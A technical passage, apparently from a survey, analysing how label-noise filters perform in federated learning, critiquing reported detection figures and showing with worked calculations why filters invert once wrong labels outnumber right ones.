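The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate. The area under this curve is often estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each mislabelled sample when samples are ranked from most to least suspicious.

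Suppose a filter ranks ten samples from most to least suspicious, and the two mislabelled ones come first and fourth. There are 16 pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled sample, and the filter ranks 14 of them in the right order, so the ROC area is 14/16, or 0.88. Precision is 1/1 at the first mislabelled sample and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75.

Suppose the client has ten times as many correctly labelled samples with the same spread of scores. Twenty of them, instead of two, rank between the two mislabelled ones. The ROC area is still 0.88, but precision at the second mislabelled sample is 2/22, and average precision falls to 0.55.

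The ROC area is easier to compare between datasets with different noise rates, but it can be high even when most flags are wrong. The precision-recall area is more sensitive to wrong flags, but it is only comparable between results at the same noise rate. Both areas measure how well a method ranks examples, and a client still has to choose a cut-off without knowing its true labels.

### The tests of confident federated learning

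Ovi and Gangopadhyay tested their label filter in the same LeNet-5 simulation with 15 clients that they used to measure the damage from flipping. On a few clients, they relabelled some MNIST images of 0 and 2 as 1, and some Fashion-MNIST pictures of ankle boots as T-shirts. They report that the filter detected the altered samples with an accuracy of over 88% on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST, with about 5% false positives.

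These errors are fairly easy to find because a boot looks nothing like a T-shirt. Fashion-MNIST also contains shirts and pullovers, which a classifier is much more likely to confuse with T-shirts, so the filter would probably miss more errors between those classes.

They also tested the filter on AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits, and UrbanSound8K, a set of city sounds. They flipped 10% to 35% of the labels, using several pairs of classes, for example relabelling a spoken 0 as a 2 or a car horn as a dog's bark. Detection accuracy averaged 93% on AudioMNIST and 90% on UrbanSound8K.

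Ovi and Gangopadhyay describe the 10% to 35% as shares of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the flips they list. The AudioMNIST flips relabel only the digits 0, 1 and 2. If a client has equal numbers of all ten digits, relabelling every sample of those three would alter only 30% of its dataset, and relabelling one digit only 10%. The percentages may be shares of the source class, in which case flipping 35% of one digit would alter only 3.5% of the client's dataset. Their estimate that the filter works up to about 35% flipped labels is ambiguous in the same way.

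The 2025 paper also doesn't state what share of the labels was altered in the image tests, and it gives no false-positive rate for the audio tests. It doesn't compare the filter with any other, or test it separately on non-IID clients. In 2023, Ovi and colleagues claimed an accuracy above 85% on CIFAR-10 and the two simpler image sets, but the 2025 paper gives no detection figure for CIFAR-10.

The most important omission is a plot of detection accuracy against the noise rate. An average accuracy of 93% could mean that the filter performs equally well at every noise rate tested, or that its accuracy falls from 99% when 10% of labels are flipped to 87% when 35% are. A client needs to know which, especially if its own labels may be worse than those in the test.

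### What "88% accuracy" could mean

Ovi and Gangopadhyay don't define accuracy either. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an equal split would give each of the 15 clients 4,000. The first table shows what their MNIST result would look like if 10% of those labels were wrong and "accuracy" meant the detection rate.

If 88% is the overall accuracy instead, the filter classified 3,520 of the 4,000 samples correctly. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 3,420 of those were correctly labelled samples that it kept, so the other 100 were mislabelled samples that it flagged. The detection rate is then 25% (100 of the 400 mislabelled samples). A filter that flagged nothing would have had an overall accuracy of 90%.

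The 88% figure is more likely to be the detection rate than the overall accuracy. A filter with a 5% false-positive rate leaves 95% of the correct labels unflagged, so its overall accuracy can be as low as 88% only if more than 7% of all labels are wrong. Ovi and Gangopadhyay write that they altered "a few samples", which suggests a smaller share.

The "5% false positives" figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the filter wrongly flagged 5% of the correctly labelled samples, which is 180 samples, or that 5% of its flags were wrong, which is only about 19. The calculations below use the first meaning, which is the standard definition of a false-positive rate but makes the filter look worse here.

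### The same filter at other noise rates

Precision depends on how many wrong labels there are to find. If e is the noise rate in the client's whole dataset, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = e · D / [e · D + (1 − e) · F]

The next table keeps D at 88% and F at 5% and varies only the noise rate, again for 4,000 samples.

| Noise rate in the whole dataset | Mislabelled samples | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Share of kept samples still mislabelled |
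|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 35 | 198 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 123 | 193 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 400 | 352 | 180 | 66% | 1.4% |
| 35% | 1,400 | 1,232 | 130 | 90% | 6.4% |

The filter's precision, the share of flagged samples that are actually mislabelled, rises from 15% at a noise rate of 1% to 90% at 35%. But the cleaned dataset is worst at 35%, where 168 of the 2,638 samples the filter keeps are still mislabelled.

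The last row is probably too optimistic, because real filters get worse as noise increases. In Brodley and Friedl's land-cover tests, the majority filter's detection rate fell to 63% at the highest noise rate, and its false-positive rate rose to 29%. With those rates, precision at 35% noise would be 54%, and 22% of the kept samples would still be mislabelled.

Testing the filter only on clients with altered labels also leaves out the false flags on the other clients. Suppose 3 of 15 clients have 10% wrong labels and the other 12 have none. If all 15 run the filter, it flags 1,056 mislabelled samples and 2,940 correctly labelled ones. Its precision is 66% on each of the three noisy clients but only 26% across the federation.

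The harm from false flags depends on what the client does with the flagged samples. Dropping 198 correctly labelled images out of 3,960 usually does little harm, but relabelling them creates 198 new errors. At 1% noise, a client that relabels every flagged sample starts with 40 wrong labels and ends with about 203, even if it corrects all 35 of the wrong labels that were flagged. For this filter, relabelling increases the number of errors whenever the noise rate is below about 5%.

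A filter that relabels samples needs a stricter measure than precision, because it can correctly flag a wrong label and then replace it with another wrong one, for example by changing the label on an image of a 7 from 1 to 9. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a study of federated learning for ophthalmology, uses correction precision, the share of accepted label changes that restore the original label. Within each run, the study also gives every method the same clients, corrupted samples and starting model, so that no method gets an easier set of errors by luck.

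### Which correct labels get flagged

A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between classes. Suppose a client has 4,000 correctly labelled samples, of which 100 belong to a rare class. If the filter flags 4% of the common samples and 44% of the rare ones, it makes 156 + 44 = 200 false flags. Its false-positive rate is 5%, but the client loses nearly half of its correctly labelled samples from the rare class.

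Such a result is plausible because every kind of filter described so far has trouble with rare classes and hard samples. A client could see this from the false-positive rate for each class, but Ovi and Gangopadhyay report only the overall rate.

The same confusion affects measurements of whole clients. Tsai and colleagues gave each of 100 clients a quality score by measuring its uploaded model's accuracy on the server's own test data and rescaling the result to between 0 and 1. Clients with more wrong labels got lower scores, but so did clients with fewer classes, even though all their labels were correct. On CIFAR-10, the score also dipped for some clients with seven or eight classes. Each client had 500 images, so more classes meant fewer images of each, and the dip disappeared when every client had 1,000 images.

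Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The distinction matters because, in their experiments, excluding clients with few classes lowered the global model's accuracy, while excluding clients with heavily mislabelled data raised it.

*FedPCA* (2025) uses a dispersion score alongside average loss to distinguish clients with rare data from clients with wrong labels. Both have a high average loss, but dispersion tends to be high for common data and low for rare data. The server sorts the clients into three groups with a three-component mixture model. Clients with high loss and low dispersion probably have rare data, and those whose loss is higher than their dispersion would suggest probably have wrong labels. This protects clients whose whole dataset is unusual from being treated as mislabelled, but it doesn't by itself protect fifty unusual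 samples on an ordinary client.

### How a test creates its errors

The way a test assigns wrong labels can make detection on non-IID clients easier or harder. With global noise, a sample can receive the label of any class in the federation, while local noise uses only classes that the client already has. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for federated learning with wrong labels, argues that local noise is more realistic, since a dentist may confuse two dental diseases but is unlikely to diagnose lung cancer.

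Global noise can make wrong labels detectable from class counts alone. Suppose a client has 1,000 images each of cats, dogs and horses, and 40% of them are given a wrong label chosen at random from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Each of the seven classes the client doesn't have then gets about 133 labels, all of them wrong, while cats, dogs and horses still have about 690 each. A rule that flags every class with fewer than 200 samples would find 78% of the wrong labels without flagging any correct ones. The same rule would find nothing under local noise, and on a real client it would delete the rare classes.

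Liang and colleagues measured how much damage each kind of noise does by training a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, plain federated averaging and no filter. The table shows the global model's test accuracy.

| Wrong labels | Same class mix on every client | Three classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 73.1% |
| 40%, global, random | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| 40%, global, to one particular class | 57.9% | 44.1% |
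| 30% to 50%, local, random | 65.5% | 17.3% |

Local noise hardly changed accuracy when all clients had the same class mix, but almost halved it when each client had three classes. One likely reason is that errors on a three-class client are concentrated in only two wrong labels. At a noise rate of 40%, each wrong label gets 20% of a class's samples, compared with about 4% when the errors are spread over nine wrong labels.

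The second and third rows also show that hard-to-detect errors aren't always the most harmful. Flipping labels to one particular class did more damage than random noise when all clients had the same class mix, but less when each client had three classes. Liang and colleagues suspect that the uneven classes cause the reversal.

Wen and colleagues also tested global and local noise on CIFAR-10. With random errors, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 42.6% with global noise to 34.2% with local noise, while accuracy under FedRG fell only from 63.3% to 60.0%. FedRG therefore doesn't depend much on the clue that global noise provides, although these figures measure the final model's accuracy and not how many wrong labels FedRG found.

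Giving every client the same noise rate may also favour filters that use training loss, because they rely on networks fitting correct labels first. The usual sign of this is that test accuracy rises, then falls as the network memorises wrong labels. In *FNBench*, a larger and more recent benchmark, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern when all clients had the same class mix and noise rate, but it did not appear consistently when the noise rate varied between clients. A warm-up period that works in a uniform test may therefore not suit a real federation.

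### Artificial flips and human errors

FNBench compares 18 training methods on artificial errors, human errors and errors from automatic labelling. About 40% of its human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are wrong. Clothing1M has a similar error rate, but its labels come from the text around photographs on shopping websites.

Most of the experiments use 100 clients, ten of which train in each round. The next table gives results for non-IID clients, with F1 scores in the first three columns and test accuracy in the last. Among the methods in the table, FedNoRo separates clean clients from noisy ones by their losses in each class and trains the two groups differently. FedELC builds on FedNoRo by also correcting labels.

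| Method | CIFAR-10, random errors (0% to 40% per client) | CIFAR-10, human errors | CIFAR-100, human errors | Clothing1M, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.7 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 69.3% |
| Co-teaching | 63.5 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 69.8% |
| RoFL | 46.6 | 52.3 | 10.3 | 71.8% |
| FedNoRo | 71.3 | 81.4 | 49.5 | 70.5% |
| FedELC | 71.6 | 82.3 | 53.0 | 71.6% |

These F1 scores measure how well the global model classifies clean test images. They aren't comparable with the F1 scores for SimiFeat in the previous section, which measure how well a filter finds wrong labels.

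Results with artificial label errors are a poor guide to results with human ones. Co-teaching was slightly better than plain averaging on random errors but 13 points worse on human errors in the same images. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging beat every other method in the table. RoFL scored highest of all 18 methods on Clothing1M but among the lowest on CIFAR-100, perhaps because a client can't form good centroids for 100 classes from a small, uneven dataset.

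Co-teaching's weak result may be partly due to Jiang and colleagues fixing the share of samples it ignores at 20% throughout the study. With that share, every sample it ignores on a client with no wrong labels is correctly labelled, and on a client with 40% wrong labels it can detect at most half of them. Jiang and colleagues admit that careful tuning would improve some of the methods, but a client without true labels has no good way to tune them.

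Plain averaging did ten points better with human errors than with random ones, even though the human noise rate was twice the average random rate. A run with all labels correct would help to explain this puzzling result, but FNBench's tables don't include one. Until someone reproduces the result, it seems unwise to conclude that human errors are harmless in federated learning.

Liang and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changes from dataset to dataset. In their tests, FedNoRo was among the most accurate methods on Clothing1M but did worse than plain averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Another method worked with a small network but failed to train VGG-16. They recommend two robust training losses, including symmetric cross-entropy, as baselines because these achieved good accuracy with little extra computation, although neither loss flags mislabelled samples.

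Methods designed for images may also fail on other data. When Jiang and colleagues classified news articles with random label errors, plain averaging scored 63.1, symmetric cross-entropy 65.4 and RoFL only 30.7. SELFIE, which gradually replaces suspicious labels with the network's own predictions, scored 37.9, although it had done well on CIFAR-10 images.

### Detection scores and the finished model

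Both benchmarks evaluate only the finished model, which is what most users care about. But a method can produce a good model without finding wrong labels, as symmetric cross-entropy does, and a good filter can lead to a poor model if it deletes the rare classes. These results therefore don't show which filter would flag the right samples for a client cleaning its dataset.

The finished model's reported accuracy also depends on how researchers choose which rounds to report. Jiang and colleagues average the last ten rounds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but for Clothing1M they report the best test accuracy from any of the 40 rounds. An operator without a clean test set wouldn't know which round was best, so the Clothing1M figures are somewhat higher than that operator could expect.

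Some scores can't be right as printed. For symmetric cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with random errors, Wen and colleagues' table lists an accuracy of 56.4%, a precision of 39.3% and an F-score of 58.9%. The CIFAR-100 test set has the same number of images in each class, so accuracy equals average recall. The F-score can't be higher than the mean of precision and recall, which is 47.8% here. The columns make sense if they alternate between random errors and errors to one particular class. In that case, the 80.6% accuracy reported for FedRG on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is really its precision, and its accuracy is about 75%.

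Measuring how much a filter helped requires two more runs with the same clients, one that trains on all the samples without filtering and one that trains only on samples whose labels are known to be correct. In Liang and colleagues' tests with three classes per client, accuracy was 73.1% with no wrong labels, so even a perfect filter probably couldn't have exceeded that. A method that reaches 70% there has recovered most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, although 70% would be a poor result if every client had the same mix of classes.

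The finished model's overall accuracy is too coarse to measure the harm from targeted flipping, as the CIFAR-10 results in the first section showed. Ovi and Gangopadhyay don't report source-class recall or target-class precision after filtering, so their tests don't show how much of that harm the filter prevents.

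## Why the check fails when wrong labels outnumber right ones

Ovi and Gangopadhyay report that their label filter can prevent an attack if the attacker has flipped the labels on less than about 35% of a client's samples. They add that it fails if the client has more wrong labels than right ones, or if its whole dataset is poisoned, because the filter uses the client's correctly labelled samples to identify the mislabelled ones.

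The explanation is sound, but the 35% figure is hard to use. Without a curve of detection against noise rate, 35% may only be the highest rate tested, as it was in the audio tests. It is also unclear whether the figure is a share of the whole dataset or of the attacked class. This makes a large difference because, depending on the pattern of errors, a filter can fail when 5% of the dataset is mislabelled or, in principle, still work at 80%.

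### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose a client has 200 images, of which 100 show an oval and 100 show a vertical stroke. Their labels are as follows.

| Image | Labelled 0 | Labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oval | 40 | 60 |
| Stroke | 60 | 40 |

If ovals are 0s and strokes are 1s, 120 of the 200 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 60%. If ovals are 1s and strokes are 0s, 80 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 40%. Anyone who can read digits knows that the rate is 60%, but a program that has only the client's images and labels can't determine this, because "0" and "1" are interchangeable names in that dataset.

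The same argument works for any noise rate q. Let f(x) be the true class of image x, and suppose an attacker swaps each label with probability q. Image x then carries the label f(x) with probability 1 − q. Now suppose the true classes are reversed and the attacker swaps each label with probability 1 − q. Image x again carries the label f(x) with probability 1 − q, this time because the attacker swapped it. Any given dataset has the same probability in both cases, so no method that uses only the dataset can tell the cases apart, even with a larger network or more data of the same kind.

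A filter's detection rate in one case is therefore its false-positive rate in the other. Suppose the noise rate is 40% and a filter flags 72 of the 80 wrong labels and 6 of the 120 right ones, for a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If those 120 labels are instead the wrong ones, the noise rate is 60%. The filter receives the same data and flags the same 78 samples, but 72 of them are now correctly labelled, so its detection rate is 5% and its false-positive rate is 90%. Of the 122 samples it keeps, 114 are mislabelled.

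Collecting more labels for each sample doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that one noisy label per sample is not enough to infer the true labels without further assumptions. With C classes, it takes at least 2C − 1 labels per sample, which is three for two classes and nineteen for ten. Because so many annotations would be expensive, the paper proposes generating the extra labels from each sample's nearest neighbours. But on the client above, about six in ten of an oval's neighbours would also have the wrong label. Even if the client hired real annotators, and each had a 60% chance of swapping the two names, their labels would fit equally well if the true classes were exchanged and each annotator had a 40% chance of swapping the names.

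### The noise rate has to stay below one half

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies how to learn a yes-or-no rule, such as which travellers are smugglers, from examples whose labels all have the same chance η of being wrong. The paper requires η to be below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information about the rule, and *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter on the same model, notes that no amount of computation can recover it. Above one half, the labels carry information again, but Angluin and Laird point out that they support the opposite rule equally well, with a smaller error rate of 1 − η.

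Their learning method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a rule is wrong about a share d of the samples, it disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong. The expected share of disagreements is

d · (1 − η) + (1 − d) · η = η + d · (1 − 2η)

At η = 0.4, the true rule (d = 0) disagrees with 40% of the labels and the opposite rule (d = 1) with 60%, so the method picks the true rule. At η = 0.6, the figures swap and the method picks the opposite rule. A network that learns to fit its labels as closely as possible will do the same.

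Angluin and Laird mention one possible solution, which they chose not to pursue. If the opposite rule is not among the rules a learner is considering, the learner could in principle notice that the noise rate is above one half. For example, a bank may know that about 1% of its transactions are fraudulent. If an attacker swaps 60% of all labels, 59.8% of the transactions will carry the label "fraud", and the bank will know from its general experience of fraud that something is wrong. It could not tell this from the labels in the dataset alone.

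A client that knew its flip rates could also repair the damage. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the correction for two classes, which multiplies the training losses by a factor of

1 / (1 − σ₀ − σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the probabilities that a 0 or a 1 carries the wrong label. With 40% swapping the factor is 5, and the corrected loss for a sample labelled 0 is three times the loss for the label 0 minus twice the loss for the label 1. On average, this equals the loss for the true label. With 60% swapping the factor is −5, and the correction treats a sample labelled 0 mainly as a 1. So labels that are 60% wrong are as useful as labels that are 40% wrong, provided the client knows which of the two it has.

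### The tipping point depends on where the errors go

With more than two classes, a client can have mostly wrong labels and still be able to clean them, because most filters depend on the correct label being the most common one among the samples of each true class.

Let e be the noise rate within a class, and let s be the share of those errors that go to the most frequent wrong label. The correct label is the most common one as long as 1 − e is greater than s · e, which means that

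e < 1 / (1 + s)

If all errors go to one label, s is 1 and the limit is 50%. If they are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, s is 1 / (K − 1) and the limit is (K − 1) / K, or 90% for ten classes. At a noise rate of 80%, 20% of the images of a 7 are then still labelled 7, and just under 9% are labelled with each wrong digit. Human errors will usually fall between these two cases. If 80% of an annotator's mislabelled 4s are labelled 9, the limit is about 56%.

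The table shows the limit for several patterns and the share of the client's whole dataset that is mislabelled at that limit.

| Client's classes | Pattern of errors | Limit within an affected class | Share of the dataset mislabelled at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal classes | random, in all classes | 90% | 90% |
| Three equal classes | random, among the client's own classes | 67% | 67% |
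| Ten equal classes | each class to one particular other class | 50% | 50% |
| Ten equal classes | two classes swapped | 50% | 10% |
| Ten equal classes | one class flipped one way | 50% | 5% |

If 0s make up a tenth of a client's data and an attacker relabels 60% of them as 2s, only 6% of the dataset is mislabelled, but most of the 0s have the wrong label. This client's data is harder to clean than data with 60% random errors in every class. If a filter is said to work "up to 35%", the client's overall error rate could therefore be far below that limit even though the rate in the attacked class is well over it.

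Few experiments have measured how well filters work at such noise rates. Northcutt and colleagues tested rates up to 70% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, with errors between every pair of classes, confident learning's default method improved test accuracy by only about five points over no cleaning. Pruning by noise rate improved it by 14 points, although the two methods were almost equal at 40% noise. The estimates of how often each label occurs with each true class also got worse. Their typical error was about 0.004 at noise rates of 20% and 40%, but between 0.010 and 0.017 at 70%. The average entry in the ten-by-ten table of estimates is only 0.01, because the entries add up to 1.

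If the errors were purely random, a 70% noise rate would still be below the limit for ten classes. But these noise rates varied between pairs of classes, so the correct label was probably not the most common one in every class. The network also had only about 15,000 correct labels to learn from. The researchers report precision and detection rates only for 20% and 40% noise, so their results don't show whether, at 70%, the filter had become more likely to keep a wrong label than a correct one.

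### Confident learning when 60% of the labels are swapped

Confident learning's formulas show how a filter comes to reject correct labels. The figures in this and the following examples are calculations, not test results. They assume ideal probabilities, meaning that the probability the model gives each label for a sample equals the rate at which the sample's true class receives that label.

Suppose a client has 100 images of a 0 and 100 of a 1, and an attacker has swapped 60% of the labels in each class. The model gives every image a probability of 0.4 for its correct label and 0.6 for the wrong one.

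The 100 images labelled 0 include 40 real 0s and 60 real 1s. The threshold for class 0 is their average self-confidence:

t₀ = (40 · 0.4 + 60 · 0.6) / 100 = 0.52

By symmetry, the threshold for class 1 is also 0.52.

| Images | Given label | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Counts as | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real 0s | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | flags, wrongly |
| 60 real 0s | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | keeps, wrongly |
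| 40 real 1s | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | flags, wrongly |
| 60 real 1s | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | keeps, wrongly |

The filter flags all 80 correct labels and keeps all 120 wrong ones. It estimates a noise rate of 40%, which would be correct if the classes were reversed. The thresholds don't reveal the error, because they are also 0.52 when 40% of labels are swapped.

Filters based on loss or similarity fail in the same way. Early in training, a correct label has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92 and a wrong one −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so the loss filter flags the correct labels. In the similarity filter, the neighbours' vote also favours the wrong label, by six to four on average.

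### One-way flipping into a clean class

Confident learning can do better when the errors go in only one direction. Suppose the client has 100 real 0s and 100 real 2s, and the attacker relabels 60 of the 0s as 2s but leaves the real 2s unchanged. The model gives each real 0 a probability of 0.4 for label 0 and 0.6 for label 2, and each real 2 a probability of 1 for label 2.

All 40 images labelled 0 are real 0s, so the threshold for class 0 is 0.40. The 160 images labelled 2 include 60 real 0s and 100 real 2s, which gives

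t₂ = (60 · 0.6 + 100 · 1) / 160 = 0.85

| Images | Given label | Confident learning | Filter that compares the label with the top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real 0s | 0 | keeps | flags, wrongly |
| 60 real 0s | 2 | flags | keeps, wrongly |
| 100 real 2s | 2 | keeps | keeps |

The most probable label for every real 0 is 2, so a filter that compares this prediction with the given label removes the 40 correctly labelled 0s and keeps the 60 mislabelled ones. Confident learning makes no mistakes here, because a probability of 0.6 is low for the label 2, which real 2s receive with probability 1.

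This success depends on a tie between the threshold and the real 0s' probability for class 0, which are both 0.40. If the model's errors push half of these probabilities slightly below the threshold, confident learning no longer counts those images, and it flags only about 30 of the 60 wrong labels. This failure is fairly mild, because the filter still keeps the 40 correctly labelled 0s, which now outnumber the 30 remaining mislabelled ones.

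A network whose predictions reproduce the label noise does more damage. Suppose it predicts "2" with certainty for 60% of the 0s and "0" with certainty for the rest, regardless of their given labels. The thresholds stay at 0.40 and 0.85, but confident learning now flags 24 of the 60 wrong labels and 24 of the 40 correct ones. Removing the flagged images raises the mislabelled share of the 0s from 60% to 69%. The thresholds protect the client only if the network's probabilities reflect its uncertainty and it doesn't memorise individual labels.

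### Why one-way flipping can be easier to undo

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, explain why a client can sometimes recover a class in which most labels are wrong. They start from the given labels. Let π₀ be the share of samples labelled 0 that really belong to the other class, and π₁ the corresponding share for the label 1. Their condition is

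π₀ + π₁ < 1

The share of wrong labels among images given each of the two labels must sum to less than 1. Without this condition, exchanging the classes always gives another valid solution, as with the ovals and strokes. The condition still allows one share to be close to 1 if the other is small enough. In the one-way example, none of the images labelled 0 are mislabelled and 60 of the 160 labelled 2 are, so the sum is 0.375. With 60% swapping, the sum is 1.2, which is over the limit.

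In terms of flip rates, the condition is that the two rates add up to less than 1. For two classes, this is also the row condition in Northcutt and colleagues' theorems. If a client had 70% of its 0s labelled 1 and 20% of its 1s labelled 0, confident learning with ideal probabilities would still find every error. But those probabilities would be only 0.04 to 0.06 above or below the thresholds.

Blanchard and colleagues apply their model to a particle detector that records both neutrons and gamma rays. A strong gamma-ray source gives samples that are almost all gamma rays. Nuclear fission emits both kinds of particle, so nearly half of the samples labelled "neutron" may be gamma rays. The researchers can still estimate the two shares because the gamma-ray label is reliable.

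They also show that contamination doesn't change how samples rank by their resemblance to one class rather than the other, as long as the sum is below 1. By the same algebra, the ranking reverses when the sum is above 1, so the samples that look most like real 0s seem most typical of the label 1. A more accurate model would only make this reversal more reliable.

*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) sets the stricter condition that each class must receive its correct label more often than any single wrong one. It states that the class is otherwise impossible to identify correctly. One-way flipping at 60% violates this condition but meets Blanchard and colleagues' condition. The stricter condition is right for a method that picks the most common label for each kind of image, but Blanchard and colleagues also use the difference between the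 samples that carry each label.

Their approach requires errors to occur at random among the samples of a class. Otherwise, the 100 real 0s in the example could be an unusual style of 2, with 40 of them wrongly labelled 0. That explanation involves only 40 errors, while the true one involves 60. The approach also requires that neither class be partly made up of samples that look just like the other class. If some fraudulent transactions look just like honest ones, a bank can't tell whether they are real frauds or honest transactions mislabelled as fraud.

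### A client without the target class

In the one-way example, the real 2s raise the threshold for class 2 above the 0.6 that the mislabelled 0s reach. A client with no real 2s does not have this protection.

Suppose the client has the same 100 real 0s, with 60 of them labelled 2, but no images of a 2. Every image has a probability of 0.4 for the label 0 and 0.6 for the label 2. The thresholds are also 0.4 and 0.6, so every image reaches both. Confident learning then chooses the label with the higher probability, so it counts every image as a 2. It flags the 40 correct labels and keeps the 60 wrong ones.

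Blanchard and colleagues' condition fails here because every image labelled 2 is mislabelled, so the sum is exactly 1. The images labelled 0 or 2 are all real 0s that the attacker divided at random between the two labels. Nothing in the client's dataset shows whether they are 0s with 60% mislabelled or 2s with 40% mislabelled.

A few real 2s help only a little. The next table shows how far above 0.6 the model's probability for the label 2 can rise before confident learning counts a real 0 as a 2.

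| Real 2s on the client | Threshold for class 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | none |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.782 | 0.182 |
| 100 | 0.850 | 0.250 |

With ten real 2s, an error of 0.06 is enough to make the filter flag a correctly labelled 0. Errors of this size are likely when a network is trained on only about a hundred images.

This weakness matters in federated learning because many clients lack some classes. An attacker who supplies a client's labels can choose a target class that the client doesn't have. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions may do the same by accident.

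### Why filters fail before one half

The limits calculated so far assume ideal probabilities and unlimited data. Real filters start to fail below those limits, so a practical limit of around 35% is plausible, even though Ovi and Gangopadhyay don't show how they arrived at it.

Small classes are one reason wrong labels can outnumber right ones on a client. If each label in a class has a 40% chance of being swapped, a client with ten samples of that class has a 17% chance of getting more wrong labels than right ones, and a 20% chance of a tie. In a federation of 100 such clients, about 17 would have a wrong majority, even though most labels across the federation would be right. With 50 samples per client, the chance of a wrong majority is still about 6%.

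Noise also makes it harder to tell a good rule from a slightly worse one. By Angluin and Laird's formula, a rule that is wrong on 5% of samples disagrees with the labels more often than the true rule does, by four labels per hundred at a noise rate of 10% but only one per hundred at 40%. Detecting a difference a quarter as large takes roughly 16 times as many samples, which is more than a federated client can usually collect.

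The model's own errors have a similar effect. Suppose two classes are swapped at rate e, and the model's probability for the true class varies around its ideal value of 1 − e with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows the results when the client removes every sample whose label differs from the more probable class.

| Noise rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of kept samples still mislabelled |
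|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 35% | 84% | 16% | 9% |
| 45% | 63% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% | 75% | 82% |

The standard deviation is invented, so the exact figures don't matter, but they show that a filter gets worse gradually as the share of wrong labels rises. When 45% of labels are wrong, the filter is already poor. It removes more than a third of the correct labels, and a third of the samples it keeps are mislabelled. At 35% it still helps a great deal, although it removes 16% of the correct labels, which may be too many for some clients.

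Errors may also be concentrated in one part of a class. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans of a disease, 25 of them from a portable machine, and a technician wrongly labelled 20 of those 25 as healthy. The noise rate is 20% for the disease overall but 80% for the portable scans. If the model can recognise portable scans, the filter may keep the 20 wrong labels and flag the 5 correct ones.

An attacker can deliberately make wrong labels outnumber right ones. Angluin and Laird contrast their random errors with a model in which an adversary controls a share of the examples and can choose both the inputs and the labels. They cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of rules, no algorithm can learn reliably if the share of such examples is at least as large as the acceptable error rate. For these rules, an algorithm can't reliably reach 95% accuracy if 5% of the examples are malicious.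 Label flipping is a weaker attack because it leaves the inputs unchanged, but it can cause the same problem. If an attacker flips every label in one recognisable twentieth of the data, the result looks exactly like honest data from a task with a different rule for those samples.

### What an inverted filter does to the data

When wrong labels outnumber right ones, filtering is worse than doing nothing, because the unfiltered dataset still contains correct labels that partly cancel the wrong ones. In the swapping example, a network trained on all 200 images would learn to give images of a 0 a probability of about 0.6 of being labelled 1. After filtering, every remaining image of a 0 is labelled 1, so that probability approaches 1.

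The client's own measurements suggest that the cleaning worked.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 200 | 120 |
| Labels that agree with the cross-validated prediction | 60% | 100% |
| Noise rate estimated by confident learning | 40% | 0% |
| Labels that are actually correct | 40% | 0% |

A second run of the filter on the cleaned dataset would remove nothing. If the client sends the server a health score based on the estimated noise rate, the score rises from 60% to 100%.

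Filtering reduces the client's weight in the average if the server counts only the remaining samples, but the client's update still does more damage than it would without filtering. Suppose the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5 before a training step. Without filtering, the 80 correct labels cancel 80 of the 120 wrong ones, leaving a net push equal to 40 wrong labels. After filtering, only the 120 wrong labels remain, so the push is three times as strong, even with the client's lower weight.

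Relabelling the flagged samples does more harm than dropping them. If the client changes the 80 flagged labels, all 200 labels are wrong and the client keeps its full weight, so the net push towards the wrong labels is five times as strong as without a filter. This may partly explain why FedCorr, which relabels samples, did worse than plain averaging in FedCova's test with 70% noise on most clients.

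With one-way flipping, a filter that relies on the top prediction deletes every image labelled 0. The client's remaining images of 0s are all labelled 2, so they train the global model to classify 0s as 2s. If few other clients have 0s, the filter has also removed some of the federation's only correctly labelled examples of them.

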